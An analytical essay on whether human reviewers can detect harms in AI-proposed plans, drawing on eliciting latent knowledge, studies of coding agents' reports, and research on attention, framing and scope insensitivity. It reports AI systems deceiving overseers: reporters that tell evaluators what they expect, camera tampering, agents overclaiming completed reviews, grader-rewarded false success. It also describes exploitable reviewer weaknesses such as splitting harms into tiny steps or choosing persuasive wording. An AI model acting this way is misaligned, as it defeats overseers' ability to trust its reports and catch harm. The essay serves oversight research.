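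### Asking about what is missing

A reviewer who suspects the page is incomplete can ask questions. This is a good reply to the arithmetic above, because each truthful answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of remaining combinations. After 180 such questions only one is left, and a committee could ask that many in a day or two.

It is hard to know which 180 questions to ask. A paramedic on the committee would probably ask about ambulances, while a committee of road engineers might not. Someone could instead ask, "Is there anything in this plan that I would object to?" That covers every topic, but the AI again has to choose what to mention. If it hasn't learned that people value a music collection, its answer will still leave out the loss of one.

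A commenter signing as Eli sketched a planning system that combines both kinds of question. It would simulate many plans for a request such as "cure cancer" and use a model of the user to rank them by how much the user would like them. Eli considered ranking them by how likely the user was to approve them, but rejected this because it would favor plans that deceive the user. The user could explore a simulation of each plan over any period of time, with explanations simple enough for a five-year-old, or whole textbooks if the AI had invented a new field of science. The system would also point out the consequences most likely to upset the user.

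The same model of the user ranks the plans and chooses the warnings, so one gap in it can cause both to fail. Eli acknowledges that if the model lacks something the user cares about, an abhorrent plan could rank highly and the system would never flag the abhorrent part. The suggested remedies are to have large teams spend a long time exploring the simulations and to prefer reversible plans. A varied team helps because its members will ask different questions, as the paramedic and the engineers would. AI critics that look for omissions may also help, and a later section covers experiments with them.

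### The diamond in the vault

Questions also help only if the answers are honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this with an imagined case in which the description is a video. An AI protects a diamond by operating a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a proposed series of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

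Because people only have to judge the predicted video, they can use the machinery in ways they couldn't have worked out themselves. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal. The prediction would be accurate, since the camera will show exactly that, and people would be right to like what they see, but the harm would be missing because the camera doesn't record it.

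More cameras would make tampering harder, especially if they were pointed at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. A sufficiently capable planner might find actions that fool every camera, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a guard to look might not reveal the truth either, because in the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

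They would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so the information must be somewhere inside it. They call this latent knowledge because it doesn't appear in the video. They consider adding a component called a reporter, which would answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on easy cases, where any tampering is obvious and they can be confident of the right answer, and then use it on cases they can't judge.

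The trouble is that two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into words. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases the person is right, so for every training question *x*,

*honest(x) = simulator(x).*

Both reporters will get the same score if it is based only on these answers, so the score gives no reason to prefer the honest one. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. People most need an honest answer then, but the second reporter would tell them that the diamond is safe.

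Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress, either on solving the problem or on understanding clearly why it is hard. There has been more progress on understanding the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues define the problem mathematically but offer no solution. They count an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable according to the AI's own model of the world. They prove two results about training that rewards an AI when an evaluator judges its answers correct.

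In the first case, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the AI can learn. An AI that earns as much reward as possible will reproduce those mistakes, so it can't be honest. In the second case, the evaluator is right about every training case but would be wrong about some case outside the training set. If the training method doesn't distinguish between AIs that do equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label a set of programs as working or broken, and the AI might learn either to detect broken programs or to predict the engineer's labels. Both would match the labels, so the difference would appear only when the AI meets a bug that the engineer would miss.

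The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than the AI's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using information about the AI's internal workings to give feedback. On the other hand, they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world using the same variables. An AI that used very different concepts might have no straightforward answer to a question about the diamond.

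*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes designing the system to be honest. An "Explainer" must state in words the hidden factors that a prediction relies on, and training penalizes explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent. That might be enough to reveal the ambulance delay, which is easy to describe. But the proposal doesn't rule out that parts of the system hold beliefs the system can't put into words, which the explanation would leave out.

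### Searching for plans that pass inspection

In 2014, Armstrong used the term "siren worlds" for possible futures that look irresistible to anyone who inspects them but contain terrible things where nobody looks. He first imagined an evil AI that has to describe futures honestly and can only choose which ones to show. A whole future contains far more than people can inspect, so the AI could show them a siren world. He argued that even without an evil AI, a search through all possible futures for the one that does best on inspection could find a siren world. He proposed searching less, for instance by taking the first acceptable future. Suppose one plan in a thousand passes inspection and deserves to, while one in a billion passes only because its faults are hidden. If a planner goes through the plans in random order and takes the first that passes, it will choose a bad one about once in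 a million times. It loses that protection if it looks at every plan and takes the most impressive.

### How accurately do AI agents report their work?

The best evidence about existing systems comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for software developers and then report what they did. Most of this evidence concerns finished work, which should be easier to describe than the results of a plan because the agent doesn't have to predict anything and has a record of its commands.

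Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve AI models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. By model, the combined rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

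The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but anyone who read their reports would have known to look further. An accurately described review can therefore be safer than a falsely described one that catches more defects.

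These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and designed them to be demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests on small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Most of the fourteen agent setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst did so in 2 of 12 runs. Twelve runs are too few to rule out an occasional problem, since an agent that did this 20 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of never doing it in 12 runs. But the contrast suggests that false reports are more common when a job is long and tedious, as describing a large plan would be.

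Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change but were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

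Reports from everyday work are more accurate, but errors are still common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a developer challenged them, 69 percent overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The tests and changes were real, so a reader who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

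A study that relies on developers' complaints can't show how often false reports go unnoticed. In the 20,574 sessions covered by *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Smyth and colleagues found that inaccurate reporting made up about 23 percent of the problems, but the study counted a problem only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected. The reports that nobody questions matter most for plan approval. The random sample that Yang and colleagues checked is better evidence about these because it didn't depend on complaints.

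Yang and colleagues also built an AI detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. A city could use a similar detector to check what an AI had already done to the traffic lights. It would be less useful for deciding whether to approve the plan, because there would be no record yet to check the plan against.

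Reports also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,115 real coding sessions that included a report. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Short reports aren't necessarily a fault, since no developer wants to read about every action. But reports from sessions whose code the developer later changed or removed were almost as complete as the others, with a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, so a reader couldn't use the amount of detail to tell whether the work needed correcting.

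Agents also often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a stated plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the steps. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. Their measure is coarse because it sorts all of an agent's actions into six types. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires an agent to carry out every checkable step in the order it declared. On a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-V4 passed in about a quarter of its runs.

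An agent can reasonably change its plan as it learns things during the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that developers were no more likely to modify the code when an agent had strayed further from its plan. But a reviewer's approval covers only the plan they read. If the AI decides halfway through that traffic would flow better with a forty-first junction closed, nobody has considered what that closure would do. The city could use software to compare each closure with the approved list and stop the work until a reviewer has looked at any addition. That would catch the forty-first closure, but it wouldn't reveal the ambulance delay from the first forty, because the reviewer had already approved them.

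## Can people miss a harm that is accurately described to them?

Suppose the city's AI corrects its description of the traffic plan to state that ambulances serving one district will take twelve minutes to reach the hospital instead of eight, and that about 20 more patients a year will die. A reviewer could still approve the plan by mistake. They might be thinking about something else when they read that sentence, or the wording might make 20 deaths sound like very few. With other plans, they might be unable to imagine what living through the outcome would be like, or might dismiss a harm as tiny when thousands like it add up to a large one. They might also understand the harm and see nothing wrong with it because their own standards are mistaken.

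### Looking for something else

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task noticed it. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something unexpected in full view while concentrating on a task.

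*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Radiologists may be right to ignore a gorilla in a scan because it doesn't hurt the patient, but that reasoning doesn't apply to these findings.

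People reviewing plans mostly read text, and some evidence suggests that readers have the same problem. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television show *Doctor Who*, and 33 of them noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal eye examination result placed between two sentences about the patient's bones, and only ten noticed it. The eye result was harmless, and some physicians may have seen it without mentioning it. But the difference suggests that a sentence is easier to miss when it sounds like the sentences around it. Reviewers could miss "Response intervals in the northern district will lengthen" in a traffic report for the same reason.

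Hults and colleagues warn that many medical studies don't clearly demonstrate inattentional blindness, because the participants had some reason to look for the thing they missed. The gorilla experiment is therefore an imperfect model for plan approval, since a reviewer knows that a plan may be harmful and is supposed to look for the harm. Experiments on rare targets are a closer model, because their participants know what they are looking for but seldom find it.

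### When almost every plan is fine

Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran the best-known of these experiments in 2005. Volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and about 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. Later researchers found similar effects in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

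Professional screeners usually look for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Catastrophic plans will be even rarer if designers have done their job.

This weakens an earlier argument for removing most of the bad plans before review, which assumed that the reviewer would still catch the same share of those that remained. Suppose a reviewer with the error rates from the luggage experiment reads 1,000 plans. If 500 are bad, the reviewer misses 7 percent of them and approves 35. If only 10 are bad, the reviewer misses 30 percent and approves three. Cutting the number of bad plans by a factor of 50 still helps a great deal, but it cuts false approvals by a factor of only about 12.

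Reviewers also have a vaguer target than someone looking for a tool, because "anything that would seriously harm people" is a very broad category. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, volunteers searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the objects from the categories were rarer than the specific objects, the volunteers missed 37.5 percent of the category objects and 5 percent of the specific ones.

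Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), who tested 60 people, mainly blame mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that, in some circumstances, people miss targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too fast. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" two hundred times in a row could easily develop the same habit, and clicking a second button to confirm might become part of it.

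The error is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and others tried to reduce it, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and telling people after each answer whether they were right. Those people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. An office that reviews plans could copy this method by mixing in plans it knows to be bad and telling reviewers afterward which ones they were. Rewards for finding rare targets also help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that how often a target appears affects people more than how much they earn for finding it.

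It may help more to tell readers what to look for. Hults and colleagues mention a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists reading the scans in the usual way missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one lesion in 55 or 56 of the patients, on average. For the traffic plan, the city could ask one reviewer to check only what happens to emergency services. This works only for harms that somebody has thought to list, and written specifications have the same limitation.

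Experience doesn't reliably protect people from missing the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. They take this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to ignore details irrelevant to the match. But in a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, a third of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 percent of trainees. Experience may have helped the officers because the gun, unlike the gorilla, was relevant to the task. If so, expert reviewers should be good at spotting the harms that people in their profession worry about and may be worse than laypeople at spotting others.

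### The same facts in different words

A reviewer can also read every word and still have the wording influence the verdict. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients live:

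- Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years.
- Of 100 people who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years.

Some people choosing between surgery and radiation read how many patients survive, and others read how many die. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 are dead within a year and 66 within five years, with corresponding figures for radiation. Subtracting from 100 converts either version into the other. Yet 18 percent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the mortality figures, as Amos Tversky, one of the researchers, reported again with Daniel Kahneman in 1986. Reading that ten patients die during treatment seems to put people off surgery more than reading that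 90 live through it. The wording also affected physicians, who read such figures as part of their work.

In the traffic example, suppose ambulances make 10,000 emergency journeys a year in the affected district. The AI could truthfully write that 20 more patients a year will die, or that the plan will make no difference to the survival of 99.8 percent of emergency patients. If a reviewer would reject the plan after reading the first description but accept it after reading the second, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

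The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions often carries information, so readers who respond to wording may be more sensible than they seem. A doctor who mentions the 90 survivors probably thinks well of the operation, and it's reasonable for a patient to take the hint. This reasoning doesn't help reviewers much, because the hint is useful only if the writer has good judgment and wants to share it. If a system picks whichever wording is more likely to win approval, a reviewer who trusts the wording will put the most trust in descriptions chosen to persuade them.

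McNeil and colleagues suggested that knowing about these effects could help doctors and patients make better decisions. Requiring both versions side by side is more dependable, because the writer can't exploit the choice between them. That works when the equivalent description is easy to find, as when subtracting the chance of living from 100% gives the chance of dying. It's harder when the description is a single loaded word. One writer might call a street closure "calming" and another "severance", and there is no similar way to convert one word into the other.

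### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Sometimes the size of a harm has little effect on how people answer survey questions about it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected governments to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see, based on surveys asking how much people would pay to protect it. Exxon hired economists to test whether such surveys could be trusted.

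Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia about waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that covering the ponds with wire nets would save 2,000 birds, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The researchers set aside about 29 percent of the answers, mostly because they weren't numbers or were protests against the question. The remaining shoppers were willing to pay an average of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the amounts to rise with the number of birds.

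The result started a long dispute. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Shoppers who cared about the species' survival rather than each bird could reasonably have thought these were nearly the same. Carson also criticizes the quick interviews in shopping malls and a few enormous answers. When he reanalyzed the data without the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers, people said they would pay significantly more to save a larger share of the birds. He concedes that this survey probably still counts as evidence of insensitivity, but his main claim is that it isn't typical. He cites more than 30 other tests to argue that careful surveys usually avoid the problem.

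Both sides had a stake in the result, since Exxon paid for the first study and Carson had worked on Alaska's own estimate of the damage. The two sides haven't settled the matter since. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still answering Desvousges in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), 24 years after he and his colleagues published the bird survey.

Carson's reanalysis shows that people responded somewhat to the number of birds saved, but a reviewer would need to be much more sensitive to the size of a harm. His equation predicts that people would pay about $47 to save almost none of the birds and $64 to save 2 percent of them, so saving a hundred times as many birds raises the payment by about a third. Carson replies that economic theory only requires people to pay more for more birds, not any particular amount more. That may be right for birds, since someone might care mainly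 about preserving the flock. It would be a strange attitude toward human deaths, because most people would say that 200 deaths are far worse than two.

Many verdicts don't require a sense of scale. A reviewer who would reject any traffic plan that kills people doesn't need to feel the difference between two deaths and 200. Scale matters when the reviewer has to weigh the deaths against something else, such as fewer road accidents across the rest of the city. If they give the deaths about the same weight however many there are, they will reject good plans that cause few deaths and approve bad plans that cause many.

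Letting people compare alternatives probably helps. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues, co-author Kevin Boyle notes that each shopper in the study saw only one number of birds, whereas store customers can see the alternatives to what they are buying. He cites a later study in which people who chose between several levels of protection responded more to the amount. The city could similarly show the reviewer the traffic plan next to a version that kills two people a year and another that kills 200.

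### What it would be like to live there

Many judgments of an outcome rest partly on a guess about how people would feel in it. Timothy Wilson, who worked on the jam and poster experiments, and his fellow psychologist Daniel Gilbert have spent much of their careers showing that people guess badly even about their own feelings. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be if their university gave them a permanent post or turned them down. The professors expected rejection to make them much less happy for several years. But people the university had turned down in the previous five years were about as happy as those it had promoted. Gilbert and Wilson think people forget how good they are at explaining away disappointments, and how much else will be going on in their lives.

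Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that part of this error comes from how the questions are asked. People who predict how they will feel after an event tend to say how they will feel *about* it, and researchers then compare these predictions with how others feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the error also appears in studies that ask about the same feeling both times.

If reviewers usually overestimate how long a bad outcome would make people miserable, that error will lead to false rejections more often than false approvals. But people also overestimate how long good things will please them. A reviewer of a plan to move a village into larger houses might expect the extra bedrooms to please the residents for years, when the residents would stop noticing the rooms after a few months and go on missing their neighbors.

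Reports from people who have had an experience can help others predict how they would feel about it. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and his colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him made more accurate predictions than those who had seen his photograph and profile, yet most of the women thought the profile would be more useful. A description of a plan could include reports from people who have lived through something similar, which is the kind of evidence that Popper thought made evils easy to agree on. Reviewers may need persuading to rely on these reports.

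The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some experiences raise a deeper problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it's wonderful, but that you can't understand what it's like until you become one. Paul argues that you can't make this choice rationally in the usual way, by working out how much you would value each outcome, because the value depends on what the experience is like. Becoming a vampire might also change what you care about. She thinks people deciding whether to have a child face the same difficulty.

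Suppose a plan would give everyone a drug that ends grief. Reviewers are told, truthfully, that people who take it will never grieve again and will remember the dead with mild affection. A reviewer who has never lived without the possibility of grief may not know what they are being asked to approve. If Paul is right that they could learn this only by experiencing it, a longer description wouldn't help.

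Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies that people can choose rationally without this knowledge if they treat it like any other uncertainty. They don't need to know what an experience is like, only how likely it is that they would value it highly or hate it. Suppose a trial of the drug suggests that 80 percent of people value the change at +10 and 20 percent at −50, on a scale where zero means no change. The expected value is

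*0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2,*

so the reviewer should reject the drug, even with no idea of what it feels like. This seems right as far as it goes, and it gives designers a good reason to run trials. It's less convincing if the drug changes people's standards. Volunteers who can't grieve may be poor judges of whether grief was worth keeping.

Pettigrew discusses that case in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people average the values of their present and future selves, giving each self some weight. Suppose the reviewer now values a life without grief at −20 but would value it at +30 after taking the drug. If *w* is the weight of the future self, approval makes sense when

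*−20(1 − w) + 30w > 0,*

which means when *w* is more than 0.4. Even the most accurate description of the drug wouldn't tell the reviewer which weight to choose. Two reviewers who agree about everything on the page could reach opposite verdicts because one of them gives more say to the people they would become.

### One second at a time

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known story, the Harmless Torturers, about harms too small to notice. At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. By the end of the day, the victims are in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

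Suppose one turn of the switch adds one unit of pain, the smallest difference a victim can feel is 20 units, and 1,000 units is agony. A truthful description of one torturer's day would be that each victim's pain rises by one unit, a twentieth of what they could notice. A reviewer might well approve that description, and then approve it 999 more times, bringing the total to agony. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

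Plan reviewers could make this mistake about the ambulances. They would reject a plan that delays every ambulance by four minutes and kills 20 patients a year. But suppose the AI proposes 240 separate plans over several years, each adding one second to every journey. If deaths are proportional to the delay, each plan causes one death every 12 years. The reviewers might call that negligible each time and end up approving the same four-minute delay. This could happen without the AI intending it, as long as it shows the reviewers only what each plan would change.

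Some philosophers doubt that harms can be imperceptible in this way. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that some turns of the switch must make a noticeable difference, because a victim who never felt worse after any turn couldn't end the day in agony. If one turn in 20 adds 20 units of pain, each torturer has a 5 percent chance of adding 20 units to a given victim's pain, so the expected harm is again one unit. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no exact turn at which the pain becomes worse, just as there is no exact grain at which a few grains of sand become a heap. They disagree about what one torturer does, but neither would deny that the victims are in agony, which is what a reviewer needs to see.

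Adding up harms is more controversial when they fall on different people. If the traffic plan makes a million drivers each wait an extra minute, they lose almost two years in total. T. M. Scanlon denies that such totals can always outweigh a serious harm to one person. In his example, a worker is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and a rescue would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the worker however many people are watching. Parfit's case is different because the thousand small harms all fall on the same people. A useful description would therefore give both the total harm and the amount the worst-affected person would suffer from all the plans together. It should measure this from the day the reviewer started approving plans, since each new plan adds only a second to the previous day's delay.

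### When the reviewer's standards are wrong

A reviewer might be given a plan to make meat cheaper by raising ten times as many chickens indoors. The description would include the size of each cage, the number of birds with broken bones and the age at which the chickens die. The reviewer could understand all of it and still approve the plan. If chickens' suffering matters as much as some philosophers believe, the reviewer would have approved something terrible.

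The problem here is the reviewer's standards. The plan's outcome is acceptable by those standards, so this isn't a false approval by the definition used so far. A slave owner who read an accurate account of a new plantation might likewise have approved it, because his standards accepted slavery.

Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that people today are probably guilty of some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. He points out that many past societies kept slaves, persecuted religious minorities or conquered their neighbors while most of their respectable members felt no guilt, and argues that we would be very lucky to be the first society with nothing similar to be ashamed of. He also argues that a society can go wrong in a great many ways. It might be mistaken about which beings matter, what is good for them, how much it owes to strangers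 or future generations, or what effects its actions have. It has to be right about all of these to avoid catastrophe.

To illustrate the second argument, suppose there are 20 such questions and a society has a 95 percent chance of being right about each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of being right about all of them. They may not be independent, because a society that reasons well about one question is likely to reason well about others. In the extreme case where it gets either everything right or everything wrong, the chance of no error is 95 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. People who think modern societies are much better at criticizing themselves than past ones can also reject the historical comparison.

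It's also debatable how hidden the old wrongs were. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong, and so did some free people at the time. The people who failed to see it were mostly those who made the decisions. This is a reason to choose plan reviewers from among everyone the plan would affect, and also from people with unpopular moral views. Choosing reviewers this way won't protect anyone who can't take part, such as chickens or people who haven't been born.

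Williams recommends working hard to find our mistakes and keeping society flexible enough to correct them quickly. A reviewer could apply this by being especially wary of plans that would make today's values permanent. If the chicken plan turns out to be a terrible mistake, a later generation can close the farms, but it couldn't easily undo a plan that taught every future AI to regard the farms as harmless.

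### Which mistakes could a better description prevent?

One way to tell whether reviewers missed a harm is to imagine pointing to it and asking, "Did you take this into account?" A reviewer who had skimmed past the ambulance delay would look again and reject the plan. A reviewer who had been reassured by the figure of 99.8 percent, ignored the number of deaths, or approved 239 earlier one-second delays would probably do the same. These people already have the standards they need. A better description could put the deaths at the top of the first page, give them as both a number and a percentage, compare them with a smaller and a larger number, and keep a running total.

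These improvements interfere with each other. If a description gives each of 200 facts in two forms, with two comparisons and a total, the reviewer has a thousand things to read and is more likely to overlook the deaths. Somebody has to decide which facts to present this way, and they can do so only if they have already recognized which harms are serious.

A description can partly correct mistaken forecasts of how people will feel by including reports from those who have lived through something similar. The question about grief is harder, because a trial can show the reviewer how people feel after taking the drug, but not whether to trust their judgment once the drug has changed them. The reviewer of the chicken plan would say they had already taken the broken bones into account. Describing the injuries more prominently wouldn't change that verdict, but an argument about what we owe to animals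 might, and so might a second reviewer who disagreed.

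## How well do people judge AI work, alone and with help?

Researchers have also tested people on plans, programs and answers that AI systems wrote. A single accuracy score can hide false approvals or false rejections. If 95 of 100 plans are good, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five bad plans.

### Six errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the experiment closest to plan approval, had 248 people use an AI assistant for everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, and wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks. The plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair contained mistakes, while those for setting an alarm, booking flights and organizing a trip to Japan were sound. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted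 each plan to produce a correct outcome.

About half of the participants could not change the plans. Depending on the errand and the group, 79 to 97 percent of them trusted the flawed plans, and 3 to 19 percent distrusted the sound ones. They rejected few sound plans because they trusted almost all plans, averaging about 87 percent for both flawed and sound ones.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, because the assistant sometimes recovered. It paid the credit card bill correctly more than 70 percent of the time for this half of the participants. The currency plan is a fairer test because it failed every time it was left unedited. It put two transactions into one step, and the tutorial had explained that the assistant could carry out only one action per step. At least 80 percent of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it.

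The other 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 changed at least one. As a group, they slightly improved the currency plan but made all three sound plans worse. When the assistant then carried out the plans on its own, it set the alarm correctly for 95 percent of the people who couldn't edit and 75 percent of those who could. So letting reviewers edit a plan can add mistakes as well as remove them.

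People could correctly approve a plan and still get a bad result. Most people correctly trusted the plan for the Japan trip, but the assistant usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When nobody supervised the individual steps, it got the trip right for only about 5 percent of people.

These participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. They had none of their own money at stake, and saying they distrusted a plan didn't stop it. People may be more careful when they have something to lose.

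### The fiftieth request

Software developers do seem to be choosier about plans for their own projects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, but approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command.

Neither figure is an error rate, because a developer might reject a harmless plan to get something different, and approving 97 percent of commands would be correct if the other 3 percent were the dangerous ones. To measure errors, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers approved it 86.4 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent early in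 a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

The volunteers who searched luggage for rare tools did much better, missing about 30 percent. But searching was their only task, while requests kept interrupting the coding testers as they tried to do other work.

An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was using the study to justify making that check the default. It reported no rate of false rejections for either the check or the testers, so the check may have caught more partly because it blocked more commands overall. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less reason to worry about damage than they would on their own computers.

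The results still give designers a reason to ask for approval rarely. If the city in the traffic example asked its reviewer about each of the forty junction closures separately, the reviewer would probably approve each one quickly. A single request covering all forty might get more attention, but the reviewer would have more to read and so could overlook the ambulances.

### More work than people can read

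Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

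The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, and automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the company now gets 310 changes in the time it used to get 100, the number with no human review in that time rose from about 11 to about 99.

The extra unreviewed code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But people can only undo or fix problems they notice, so these measures miss security holes and other defects that take longer to appear. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

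Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. Changes that the company labeled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to acceptance. The company kept up mainly by sending a smaller share of its code to people, and bad changes that nobody reads aren't counted as false approvals by a reviewer. An office that reviews plans would face the same choice if an AI could write them three times as fast.

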